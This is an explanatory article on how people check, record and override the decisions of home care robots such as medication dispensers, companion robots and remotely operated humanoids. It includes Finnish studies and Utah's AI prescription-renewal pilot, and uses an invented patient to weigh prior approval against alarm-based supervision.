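# Human oversight of home care robots: who checks their decisions, what they must record and how people can override them

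## What home care robots decide and who can check them

A home care robot is a machine that carries out part of a patient's care by itself in the patient's home. Most are small, such as a dispenser that releases a sachet of tablets at a set time or a talking device that reminds its owner to drink. A few have wheels or legs and can fetch objects such as a cup. Human oversight means the arrangements people use to check what a robot does, stop or correct it when it is wrong, and work out afterwards what happened.

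Oversight is harder in a private home than in an institution, mostly because no staff are on site. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two settings. A care home usually has staff in the building, scheduled rounds and a set procedure for calling for help. In a private home, relatives, visiting carers or community services check in, often with long gaps between visits. Consumer protection and general privacy law govern most of what happens there, and record-keeping varies between households. As a result, many robots count as consumer or lifestyle products even when they influence care.

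Here, a dispenser "decides" only in the loose sense that it takes one action rather than another without a person making the choice at that moment.

### The machines and how far they have spread

Medication dispensers are the most established robots in ordinary home care. Typically, a pharmacy packs the tablets into a roll of sachets, one per dose time, and a carer loads the roll into the machine. Ísland.is' *Medication dispensers in home healthcare have proven their value* (2026), a page from Iceland's public services portal, describes how the device reads the information on each sachet and releases the right one at the right time. Lights, sounds and written instructions prompt the patient to take it. If the patient does not, home care staff receive a notification, according to FinCCHTA's *Evondos Medication Dispensing Service* (2022), an assessment by Finland's national unit for evaluating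 health technology. Some models also lock away an uncollected sachet so that the patient cannot take it late, on top of the next one. A dispenser therefore decides when to release or withhold a dose, when to remind the patient and when to notify staff.

The Finnish manufacturer Evondos (2026), which makes medicine dispensers, reaches more than 50,000 people and 700 organisations in eight European countries by its own count. Public providers also describe the dispensers as everyday equipment. Pohjanmaan hyvinvointialue's *Kotihoidon asiakkaan voinnin seurantaan uusi työkalu* (2026), a release from the public care authority for Ostrobothnia in western Finland, reports that about 300 people currently use them and that use began in 2019. The health service in northern Iceland has used dispensers since 2022, and Finnish researchers have studied them in working home care services. In a guarded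 official approval, FinCCHTA (2023) found that the dispenser could improve medication at home, but advised care in choosing who gets one and noted that its conclusion relied on the manufacturer's data.

The research literature alone makes medication dispensers look like an experimental technology. *A Systematic Review on Pill and Medication Dispensers from a Human-Centered Perspective* (Gargioni, Fogli and Baroni, 2024) identified 56 papers that met its criteria. Thirty-five described designs or very early prototypes, 13 described working prototypes, and only 8 dealt with products on the market.

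Reminder and companion robots are also past the pilot stage in some places. ElliQ, a tabletop device from Intuition Robotics, starts conversations, suggests activities and places calls. New York's Office for the Aging gives it to older residents for free. Fortune (2023) counted just over 300 recipients, and Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), citing the Associated Press, put the figure at roughly 750 out of about 900 units by March 2026. Entrepreneur's *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* reports that Florida and New Jersey run similar programmes. The city of Barcelona has put 600 robots into private homes and social centres, where they remind people about medicines and medical appointments and connect them with a social worker, according to Nova's Bulgarian news report *Напомнят за лекарства и поздравяват* (2026).

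*The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of social robots in real homes and concluded that the robots' integration into home-based healthcare remains limited.

Robots that handle objects or people are much rarer. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that even in care homes, where staff could step in, most deployments involve little or no physical manipulation. They treat help with dressing, feeding and moving a person as future work. In private homes, the examples are individual trials, such as one New Hampshire household's use of a Stretch, a wheeled base with a single arm.

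Humanoid robots are at an even earlier stage. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a 30-kilogram household humanoid priced at $20,000. In *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company promised that the robot would do basic tasks alone and that owners could book a 1X employee to guide it through unfamiliar ones. When the Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot that autumn, NEO completed no task without a person steering it, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Production has since begun, and 1X plans to reach its first private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. NEO is designed for chores rather than care, but it matters for home care because it brings a new kind of checker into the house, a remote operator who sees through the robot's sensors and steers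 it from elsewhere.

### Scheduled decisions and inferred decisions

The examples from here on use an invented patient, Mrs Dahl, who is 79 and lives alone. Her daughter lives in another town. Mrs Dahl takes tablets at 08:00 and 20:00, including a blood thinner, which lowers her risk of a clot or a stroke but makes any bleeding more dangerous. A nurse loads the tablets into a dispenser every two weeks. Her care plan, the instructions that professionals have set for her, lists each medicine and when she should take it.

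When the dispenser releases a sachet at 08:00, it makes a scheduled decision, which means somebody wrote down beforehand what it should do. The plan may still be out of date, the nurse may load another patient's roll, the clock may be off or the mechanism may jam. A person can find most of these errors by comparing the care plan with the machine's record, and can do so from an office, even a week later.

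Suppose Mrs Dahl also has a companion robot with a microphone and a camera, and its software has to judge whether she has fallen or is confused this evening. The software makes an estimate from sounds and images and acts if the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more falls but causes more false alarms. Checking an inferred decision like this takes fresh evidence, such as a look through the camera, a phone call or a visit from a neighbour, because neither the care plan nor any other document shows Mrs Dahl's current condition. By morning, nobody can establish whether she was confused at nine the night before unless the robot kept what it had sensed.

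If the software wrongly infers that she has not fallen, it does nothing, so nobody receives anything to check.

The robots now in homes mostly do not make the hardest inferences, though accounts of them can obscure this. Fortune describes a New York woman who fell in her television room. ElliQ heard her call out and dialled a neighbour, then her daughter in another state. The robot responded to her voice, and nothing in the story suggests that it would have noticed a silent fall. A representative of the Barcelona project told Nova that the team wanted to add automatic fall warnings in future.

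Responding to a voice also involves unreliable inference. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that speech recognition still does worse with older voices in noisy homes, especially when the speech is monotone or hesitant. A faint call from a bathroom floor with the television on is close to the worst case. They recommend that a robot ask for explicit confirmation before an irreversible step such as calling an ambulance, and that when speech fails it try another route, such as a screen prompt, and then a person. This advice is sensible for a patient who can answer, but an unconscious patient can't, so the designer also has to choose what the robot does when it gets no reply.

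A single machine can make both sorts of decision. In September 2026 Ostrobothnia began a six-month pilot, with at least 20 users, in which the dispenser's video link measures pulse, breathing rate, heart rate variability and changes in blood oxygen. Pohjanmaan hyvinvointialue states that the device processes the video locally, deletes it immediately and sends only the readings to professionals, and that the feature uses no AI. For now, a professional interprets the readings and the dispenser still releases the tablets on schedule. If a later model withheld Mrs Dahl's blood thinner because of such a reading, a nurse could no longer check the dispenser by comparing its record with the care plan. She would have to judge whether the reading was right and whether it justified missing a dose.

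### Who is in a position to check

Eight kinds of people might check a home care robot. The table shows what each can usually see, what they know and what they have the authority to do in a case like Mrs Dahl's. Titles and legal powers differ between countries, and a care provider can restrict those powers further. A practical nurse has shorter vocational training than a registered nurse and typically makes many of the routine home visits.

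| Checker | Can see | Knows best | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | The machine, the sachet, her own body | How she feels and whether she swallowed the tablets | Whether she takes a dose; whether the robot may talk to her or let an operator in |
| Relative | The home on visits; messages and video if the patient agrees | What is normal for this person | Household settings and contact numbers, but no medicines |
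| Practical nurse | The home on visits; alerts about missed doses | The daily routine and recent changes in it | The roll in the machine, but not the prescription |
| Registered nurse | Alerts, care records, sometimes live video | The care plan and what to watch for with each medicine | Parts of the care plan; whether a dispenser suits this patient |
| Pharmacist | Prescriptions and packed sachets, but not the home | Doses and interactions between medicines | The packing; can query a prescription |
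| Doctor | Records, test results, reports from nurses | Why the patient takes each medicine | The prescription |
| Remote operator | The robot's camera images | How to steer the robot | The robot's movements during a session |
| Manufacturer's support desk | Device status, faults, connection | How the machine fails | Software, technical settings, replacement parts |

No single person in the table can see the patient, understands her medicines and has the power to change them. Mrs Dahl can tell whether she swallowed the blood thinner, but only her doctor can change the dose, and he or she may not have visited her home in years. The support desk may be the first to learn that the dispenser has lost its connection, but its staff don't know what a missed evening dose means for a woman with her history. A check therefore often needs two people and a way for one to reach the other.

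People who know a patient well can also misjudge how she will manage with a device. Western Uusimaa Wellbeing Services County's *Automatic medicine dispenser brings freedom and security for those living at home* (2023) includes a nurse's account of relatives who wondered whether their mother, who had a memory disorder, could learn to use a dispenser, and were later amazed at how well it went. This is one story from the provider's own news page, but it gives a reason not to assume that a family's knowledge of the patient is enough to predict whether she can use a device.

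A camera lets a distant checker see more, but privacy protections can limit the view. NEO's operators work for the manufacturer and can connect only after the owner has scheduled a session and let them in, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on the robot. The operator looks through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, and the company promises to blur any people in the picture. That is a reasonable protection when the robot is folding laundry, but if it were helping Mrs Dahl, the blur could hide what a nurse would look at first, such as a drooping mouth or a bruise. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note more generally that clinicians may ask for detailed data while the people they care for prefer strict limits on what a robot records and shares.

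The patient has the simplest power of anyone in the table. One ElliQ owner told Fortune (2026) that he sometimes has to tell the device to leave him alone for a while. He needed nobody's permission to do this. It is an override, meaning any human act that stops, changes, replaces or reverses what a robot is doing or about to do.

### Checking before, during and after

A check before the action is a review of what the robot is going to do. For Mrs Dahl, this happens when the doctor prescribes, when the pharmacy packs the roll and when the nurse loads it. At two doses a day for 14 days, the nurse's check covers 28 releases at once. This takes little work, but the check can go out of date. If the doctor halves the blood thinner on the fifth day, the roll still holds nine days of the old dose, and even a dispenser that is working perfectly will release it until somebody changes the roll. A stricter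 check would require a professional to approve each release just before it happens.

When a robot infers a decision, people can check only its software beforehand. Engineers and clinicians can test a fall detector and choose its threshold, but no one can approve in advance its conclusion that Mrs Dahl is on the floor.

Checking during the action means that a person watches and can step in. Evondos's chief executive told Good News from Finland that the company's dispenser can release a dose when the patient is alone, with a nurse or on a video appointment. On video, a nurse can see the tablets go into the patient's mouth, whereas an empty slot in the machine shows only that a sachet has left. The Homecare Association (2025) published a British care provider's account of daily calls through a dispenser to an 85-year-old woman with dementia. During the calls, carers noticed problems with her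 personal care. The account is promotional, and no study supports its claim of 99 per cent adherence, but it illustrates how a person can notice problems that a dosing schedule doesn't cover. In an emergency, Barcelona's staff can also turn the robot's camera to find out what has happened.

The drawback is that somebody has to be available at 08:00 and again at 20:00. Much of the appeal of dispensers is that they remove this need. A home care manager in Ostrobothnia says in the Evondos release that staff need not visit at the time of the dose and can come later, and perhaps somewhat less often.

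Carers who check a robot's action afterwards start with the machine's report. fhir.fi's *FHIR Demo 2025* (2025) describes a project to send dispenser events to the carers' system, so that they can see in one place whether a patient has taken his medicine. It names missed and double doses as the two deviations to look for. The check is more useful the sooner somebody reads the report. A nurse who learns at 09:00 that Mrs Dahl's 08:00 sachet is still in the machine can ring Mrs Dahl and decide with a colleague what to do, but if she finds out when she loads the next roll, she can only record the missed dose.

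Reviewers can later count how many alarms were false. Falls that set off no alarm are harder to count because the robot's log has no entry for them. Evidence of these falls has to come from elsewhere, such as a bruise the practical nurse noticed, a hospital letter, or something the client told her daughter on the phone.

There are four competing views on which of these checks to rely on most and who should make them. Supporters of prior approval want a named professional, normally a nurse or a doctor, to agree before a robot acts on a patient. Supporters of supervision by exception would let the robot act within set limits and call a person only when something departs from the plan. A third group would give control to the patient and her family, who live with the robot and know what she wants from it. A fourth would rely on a full audit trail, a time-ordered record of what the robot and the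 people around it did, which investigators can later use to reconstruct any decision.

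## The case for a nurse or doctor deciding before the robot acts

Engineers often call prior approval "keeping a human in the loop". The clearest recent arguments for it concern prescriptions, but most of the reasoning also applies to Mrs Dahl's dispenser.

### What a professional brings to the decision

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked their state to suspend a pilot in which software renews prescriptions. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose where necessary and look for side effects or new interactions between medicines. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* quotes their warning that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar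 at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and happens to mention a headache or a rash. The clinician then has to work out whether the medicine is the cause.

Suppose Mrs Dahl slipped in the kitchen on Tuesday, told nobody and has had a headache since. Because she takes a blood thinner, the headache could mean bleeding inside her skull. At 20:00 the dispenser releases her evening sachet, as the care plan requires, and its record for the day shows no problem. A nurse handing her the tablets might notice a bruise and ask about it, and would then ring a doctor before letting her take another dose.

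The nurse also has a duty of care, a legal and professional obligation to take reasonable steps to keep the patient from harm. She knows that if she gives a dose she should have held back, her employer and her licensing body can ask her to explain why. Supporters of prior approval want someone with that responsibility to decide before the robot does anything risky. Otherwise, Mrs Dahl's daughter might have to ring the pharmacy, the home care service and the manufacturer to find out who made the decision, whatever a court might later say about liability.

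*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe that doesn't depend on nurses catching errors. She starts from the ethics of care, a tradition developed by Carol Gilligan and Joan Tronto that bases moral judgement on attention to a particular person's needs more than on universal rules. Van Wynsberghe sees care as a relationship between people that can't be reduced to a list of completed tasks. Anyone judging a care robot therefore has to ask how it affects relationships and responsibilities as well as how accurately it works.

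Somebody used to visit Mrs Dahl in the evening to give her her tablets. Handing them over took a minute, and the visitor spent the rest of the time talking with her and looking in the fridge. Even if a dispenser takes over the tablets and makes no errors, she may still have lost something that mattered to her.

This argument supports visits well, but it is weaker support for requiring approvals. A nurse who approves a dose from an office does not keep up a relationship with Mrs Dahl and cannot see the bruise. A service that let the dispenser run on schedule and used the saved time for longer visits might satisfy van Wynsberghe better than one that required a nurse to approve every sachet. Whether services use the time that way depends on their budgets and staffing. For this sort of reason, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, ethicists cited by Londoño and colleagues, want any judgement of a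 care robot to include the institutions around it.

### What caregivers think

Londoño and colleagues also used Prolific, an online research panel, to survey 298 people who reported working in healthcare or having ties to it. Of these, 152 were in the United States and 146 were in Mexico and Chile. Participants watched short videos of four robots in random order: one that delivers supplies, one that helps patients into bed, one that measures vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and a wearable frame that helps people walk. After each video, they rated the robot on seven-point scales and could add comments. The table gives the average scores for each robot overall and for intention to use it in the next year or two.

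| Robot's task | Overall rating, US | Overall rating, Mexico and Chile | Intention to use, US | Intention to use, Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering supplies | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Helping patients into bed | 5.5 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Monitoring vital signs | 5.7 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Assisting with mobility | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Both groups liked the walking frame best. The American participants liked the bed robot least, and in the comments people worried that it might malfunction and drop someone. These differences are small, though. The type of robot explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in scores on the five measures for which Londoño and colleagues give an effect size. The gap between liking a robot and expecting to use one is much larger, especially in Mexico and Chile, where participants often mentioned cost.

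Oversight came up more often with the vital-signs and delivery robots. Participants pointed out that taking someone's pulse is also a chance to talk to them, and some feared that staff would lose the skill or miss a clinical sign. They wanted caregivers to remain responsible for decisions about patients' health, and they worried most about fully autonomous systems with no human validation.

The comments are too general to count as support for prior approval. One participant asked that staff be able to intervene if needed, and a service could meet that request by letting the robot act while a person stays on call. Another objected that someone would have to watch the bed robot throughout, which would use up the time it was supposed to save. The participants were also judging videos of machines in clinical settings. The study shows what caregivers find acceptable, but it has no data on whether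 patients come to less harm when a nurse approves the robot's actions first.

### Approving a plan instead of each dose

American device law already builds professional approval into medicine dispensers, although the professional approves the schedule rather than each dose. The federal rule, 21 CFR 880.6315, covers "remote medication management systems", which consist of software, a delivery unit and packaging for the medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Class II Special Controls Guidance Document* (2007) quotes the rule and sets out how a manufacturer can meet it. A healthcare professional schedules the medicines remotely. The unit stores them, notifies the patient when a dose is due and releases it into a tray when the patient gives the command. It also keeps a record of each event for the professional.

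Class II is the middle of three American risk classes. Before selling the device, a manufacturer has to address the hazards on the FDA's list, either by following the recommendations or by giving equivalent assurance another way. The agency rates the software at its highest level of concern because a defect could make a patient miss a necessary medicine or receive the wrong one, which could cause serious injury or death. The guidance does not cover devices that only remind people to take their medicine.

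The FDA recommends that the dispensing machine identify each medicine from its label, for example by a bar code, without relying on the patient. If it cannot identify a package, or the medicine has expired, it should refuse the package and warn the user. It should also check that the number of doses inside matches the scheduled treatment. At the scheduled time, it should release the prescribed dose and verify the delivery, or warn that the medicine has not come out. It should keep a complete log of deliveries and report errors in real time. The FDA also recommends bench tests that simulate three years of use.

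The FDA advises manufacturers to limit patient control so that patients never enter any information the device uses to manage, schedule or identify a medicine. Mrs Dahl could tell such a machine that she is ready for her tablets, but not which tablets or how many to give her.

A professional approves the schedule once, and that approval covers every release until somebody changes it, so nobody with clinical training approves Mrs Dahl's 20:00 sachet at the time of release. Mrs Dahl's command shows that a person is at the machine and wants the dose, but it isn't a clinical judgement. The professional can use the log afterwards to compare what happened with the approved schedule.

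The plan can also change after the machine has dispensed a dose. In one of the FDA's examples, a patient going out for the day takes her doses with her in advance, and the professional then changes the schedule. The software should block any change to doses already dispensed and alert the professional that the new schedule starts with the next dosing period. Without that alert, the professional might assume the change had already taken effect and not realise they need to call the patient about the tablets she took with her.

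Packaging also limits what a professional can change by controlling the schedule remotely. With a roll of sachets like Mrs Dahl's, they could stop a whole sachet but could not remove one tablet from it.

Approving a schedule also does not cover decisions that nobody foresaw. If a future dispenser withheld the blood thinner because of a low oxygen reading, the doctor would have approved only "one tablet at 08:00 and one at 20:00", not the decision to withhold it. She could add a condition to the plan, such as a reading below which the machine should withhold the dose and call a nurse. But she would then be approving a rule in advance and trusting that the sensor would be right at the time.

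### Utah's pilot, where doctors approve first and step back later

The pilot that the Utah board wanted to stop, which uses software from a company called Doctronic, is an attempt to require prior approval only temporarily. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

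The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets 12-month terms for software that renews prescriptions. The patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule, then asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The list of 192 permitted medicines includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, but not warfarin, an older blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust after regular blood tests.

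Human review decreases in stages. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every decision before a prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Press accounts differ. Fortune (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 renewals per category of medicine, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10 per cent sample. The state's letter to the board, Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), is consistent with the agreement.

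In that letter, officials refused to suspend the pilot on the grounds that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, a safeguard that the programme's later stages would remove.

The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. The first doctor agreed in about 66 of those and asked for more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 6. A second doctor reviewed those 6 and found renewal appropriate in about 4. The software referred the remaining 28 requests to a doctor, who thought the referral was right in about 19 and overly cautious in about 9. The state's data sheet, which TechTarget quotes, describes such caution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome".

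In these results, at least one doctor endorsed 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. That figure somewhat favours the software, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, and might have objected to some of the other 66. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation has begun.

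An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. The office did not yet consider the evidence of benefit robust because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages.

Even a first stage with no errors would not rule out rare harm. If reviewers find no dangerous decision in 250 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent (the 95 per cent upper limit, estimated by dividing three by the number of cases). One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. Among 20,000 renewals, a rate of 1.2 per cent would mean 240 dangerous ones. After 1,250 cases with no dangerous decision, the limit falls to 0.24 per cent, or 48 in 20,000. Both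 calculations assume that reviewers notice every dangerous decision, which is doubtful because people tend to accept a machine's output unchecked (automation bias).

The doctors also judged each renewal from information the software had gathered. They could disagree with its conclusion, but they were unlikely to notice a headache the patient hadn't mentioned. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It raises the question of whether renewals should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. The slides list stronger requirements on records among the changes to the pilot. A record would show an old diagnosis or a kidney test, but not a fall earlier that week.

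Under the American dispenser rule, a professional decides on the treatment and a machine carries it out. In the last stage of Utah's pilot, software would decide whether to continue the treatment, and doctors would check only a sample of its decisions. If Mrs Dahl had both systems, her blood thinner could be renewed and dispensed without a clinician looking at her case until the next periodic evaluation, which the pilot requires. People who accept a dispenser that acts alone usually do so because a doctor is responsible for the treatment plan, so they have good reason to be stricter about renewals than about dispensing.

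### Which of Mrs Dahl's decisions need approval each time

A workable test is whether a professional has already made the decision, based on facts that are still true. The table applies this test to Mrs Dahl's care, including some tasks that her current machines cannot do.

| Decision | Approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release the 08:00 or 20:00 sachet on time | Covered by the plan | Her doctor has settled the medicine, dose and time |
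| Remind her, lock away an uncollected sachet, notify the nurse | Covered by the plan | Each step follows a fixed delay |
| Release a sachet several hours late | Each time, by a nurse or doctor | The answer depends on the medicine and on how soon the next dose is due |
| Withhold the blood thinner because of a sensor reading | Each time, by a nurse or doctor | Somebody has to judge the reading and the risk of a missed dose |
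| Change a dose or renew the prescription | Each time, by the doctor | This changes or extends the plan itself |
| Lift her from the floor | Each time, by a trained person who can see her | She may have a broken hip, and nobody can undo a bad lift |
| Call for help after a suspected fall | None | Waiting for permission could cost more than a false alarm |

A doctor or nurse can change which of these decisions the plan covers. If Mrs Dahl's doctor writes down that the morning sachet is safe until noon, the plan covers a release at 11:00. After a hospital stay, a cautious nurse might load three days of tablets instead of fourteen, so that somebody checks on her again before the fourth day.

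Supporters of prior approval can accept the exception in the last row without conceding much. They want a professional to judge whether an act is right for the patient, and a call for help brings one in.

### When the approval comes too late

Suppose the home care service ignored the table and required a nurse to approve every release. At 19:55 the dispenser sends a request. The nurse on duty is washing another patient and doesn't see it until 21:40, when Mrs Dahl is already asleep. If a lack of reply counts as a refusal, Mrs Dahl misses a dose of her blood thinner because of the approval requirement, though she has the dispenser largely to prevent missed doses. This can happen with a single patient, regardless of how many approvals a whole region would need each day.

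The FDA treats medicine stuck in the machine as a danger in itself. Its guidance recommends a backup battery and an easy way for the patient to take out her medicines if the power fails. When the battery runs low, the device should either let her remove all the packages by hand or eject them automatically. The agency accepts some loss of control over the doses so that patients can still get their medicines when the machine loses power.

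One answer is to ask the nurse to approve the evening dose earlier, such as at noon, but she would then be approving a short plan without knowing what happened in the afternoon. Another is to let the dispenser release the sachet if nobody has replied by 20:30. This gives the nurse a veto, but on her busiest evenings the dispenser would release the sachet without her review.

It makes more sense to require approval for departures from the plan than for every action the robot takes. The robot can then release a scheduled sachet without new approval, but needs approval to withhold it. This removes the delay when nothing is wrong, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do when something may be wrong and nobody answers. If a sensor suggests at 19:50 that Mrs Dahl is unwell and no nurse replies, releasing the blood thinner could worsen a bleed, while withholding it could leave her exposed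 to a clot. Neither default is safe for every patient, so her doctor has to choose one for each medicine beforehand, and the service has to name a second person who can answer if the nurse doesn't.

Doctronic's founders make a similar complaint about waiting for doctors. One of them, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30 per cent of the problem of people not taking their medicine. The figure comes from a company that sells a solution to the problem, but a patient whose prescription has lapsed does miss every dose until somebody renews it. Missed doses are easier to avoid with a renewal, however, because the patient can ask a week before her tablets run out and a doctor can take two days to reply, whereas the nurse at 19:55 has a few minutes.

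## The case for letting the robot act and calling people when something goes wrong

Under supervision by exception, the nurse would not get the request at 19:55, because the robot would contact her only when something departed from the plan. Engineers call this keeping a human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

Supporters of this approach compare the robot with ordinary home care, which also goes wrong. Without a dispenser, Mrs Dahl would depend on a carer with many other visits to make that evening, who might arrive at 19:15 or at 21:30. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that medicines missed or given at the wrong time were among the errors staff recorded most often in Norwegian home care, and the municipality of Bærum looked into automatic dispensers for that reason. If a machine can handle the routine doses more punctually, professionals can concentrate on the few that go wrong, but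 only if those few reach somebody who can deal with them.

### From an uncollected sachet to a nurse

Rantanen, Parkkari and colleagues (2017), in *An In-home Advanced Robotic System to Manage Elderly Home-care Patients’ Medications*, describe how the Evondos E300 dispenser does this. In Mrs Dahl's home, with invented clock times, an evening dose would go as follows:

1. At 20:00 the dispenser plays a spoken reminder and a sound, lights up its dose button and shows written instructions.
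2. Mrs Dahl presses the button, the dispenser delivers the sachet and she takes it out. The system records this and contacts nobody.
3. If she doesn't take the sachet, the dispenser waits until the end of a time window that staff have chosen for her, say 21:30.
4. It then moves the sachet into a locked canister, and the system alerts the home care unit.
5. A nurse rings Mrs Dahl or visits her, depending on her needs and on which medicine she has missed.
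6. If the first person doesn't deal with the alarm, the system passes it along a chain of emergency contacts.

Step 6 is escalation, which means passing an unanswered alarm to the next person on a fixed list until someone resolves it. In the Evondos system, the alarm stays active until somebody resolves the event that caused it. This is better than closing the alarm when somebody first acknowledges it, because a nurse might tap "seen" on her phone while driving, get a more urgent call and forget Mrs Dahl. The service still has to decide what counts as resolved, because Mrs Dahl saying on the phone that she feels fine is much weaker evidence than a nurse watching her take the tablets.

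The length of the window is a clinical choice. A short window brings help sooner but triggers an alarm whenever Mrs Dahl is in the bath. With a long one, a nurse may learn of a missed dose of blood thinner too late to do much about it. Once the sachet is in the canister, a late dose needs a nurse's or doctor's approval, so supervision by exception still relies on some prior approval.

Alarms for mechanical faults, such as a stuck sachet or the dispenser failing to find the seam between two sachets, go first to technical staff, who try to fix the problem remotely. If they can't, somebody goes to the home and hands over the sachet, no later than two hours after the scheduled time. Trying a remote fix first can save a nurse the journey. But the technician may know nothing about the medicine inside, so they need a fixed time at which to stop trying and call the nurse.

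*Sustainability of Digital Home Care and Health Care Services* (Melkas, Judl and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent account from Päijät-Häme, a region in southern Finland where 257 home care patients, about 15 per cent of the total, had a medicine dispenser in 2022. It draws on interviews with nine people from the care provider and three from the suppliers. It lists missed doses, power cuts and attempts to break into the machine as causes of alarms. Patients have also unplugged a dispenser or turned it upside down, which can mix up the medicines. Staff can check most of these situations by phone and rarely need a technician, but some alarms still require a visit. The researchers did not count the alarms of each kind.

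FinCCHTA, the Finnish assessment unit, advises home care organisers to plan how they will arrange the check calls and extra visits that alarms cause. Otherwise, an alarm could go to a nurse who has no time to call Mrs Dahl and no car to visit her.

### What the two Finnish studies measured

Rantanen and colleagues tested the Evondos dispenser in Espoo, near Helsinki, in 2013 and 2014. They began with 17 residents of a nursing home, where staff were close by if something failed. The dispenser failed to deliver 27 sachets in 1,371 reminders, or about 2 per cent, and engineers improved the machine and its software during this phase. The researchers then tested it with 27 patients in their own homes, who used it for a total of 727 days.

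| Result in patients' homes | Number | Share of reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to take a sachet | 2,090 | 100% |
| Dispenser failed to deliver | 15 | 0.7% |
| Dispenser delivered, patient did not remove the sachet | 12 | 0.6% |
| Patient removed the sachet on time | 2,063 | 98.7% |

After each of the 15 failures, an investigator on duty gave the patient the medicines within one to two hours. Calling a person after a mechanical failure therefore worked every time, although the people who responded were researchers.

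These results are old and come from an early version of a product that has since changed. The patients were also supervised more closely than a home care service could normally manage. Researchers watched the dosing times remotely, regularly rang or texted the patients, and were in contact with the care organisation on most days. A patient who expects a call from a researcher may be more careful to collect her tablets. Nurses had also chosen people they considered committed to their treatment. The 27 do not include two others who left within a week, one from lack of trust and one from fear of the technology.

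Oddly, the 2,075 times a patient pressed the button and received a sachet, plus the 15 failures, account for all 2,090 reminders. Either no patient completely ignored a reminder in 727 days, or the researchers counted such cases under another heading.

Evondos funded the study, its analysis and its publication. None of the authors worked for Evondos, but it paid one of them, an employee of a firm that packs medicines into doses, to help coordinate the writing. Two years later, FinCCHTA's *Digi-HTA Recommendation* (2019) still found only one peer-reviewed study of the device and called the evidence of benefit scarce.

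The second Finnish study was independently funded by the Finnish Work Environment Fund, and the researchers declare no competing interests. *Effect of robot for medication management* (Kajander-Unkuri, Vaismoradi and colleagues, 2023) followed 64 patients who received a dispenser and 46 who did not, all from a home care service in eastern Finland. Staff recorded their medication visits from Monday to Friday before the dispensers were introduced, then again one and two months later.

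In the dispenser group, visits fell from 878 to 93 after one month and to 66 after two. In the other group, they stayed almost the same, at 670, 668 and 668. Visits per patient with a dispenser fell from nearly 14 in five days to about one. Adjusted for the number of visits per day, average staff time on medicines fell from 54 minutes to 35. Most of the remaining work was loading the machine and teaching patients, including how to use it.

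A drop this large is hard to attribute to chance, but the researchers did not assign patients at random. Patients who received a dispenser lived in an area that was introducing them, and the comparison patients lived in an area that was not. Staff also left out people with memory disorders or poor eyesight, who account for much of the work of many home care services. Visits were bound to fall somewhat, because the dispenser took over the task that most of them were for.

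The study did not measure medication errors, and Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues call for research on them. It also probably missed some of the work staff do when a dispenser reports a problem, because they filled in the time form during home visits. A nurse who spent 15 minutes on the phone about an uncollected sachet had nowhere obvious to record it. The study gives a good idea of how many journeys a dispenser can save, but not of how much of the saved time staff spend answering alarms.

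### Later trials and reviews

*Medication adherence support of an in-home electronic medication dispensing system* (Arain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reports a small pilot that randomly assigned 50 people in Calgary to use either a Canadian dispenser or their existing method, such as a pill organiser. Over 26 weeks, recorded adherence averaged 98.4 per cent with the dispenser and 91.2 per cent without it.

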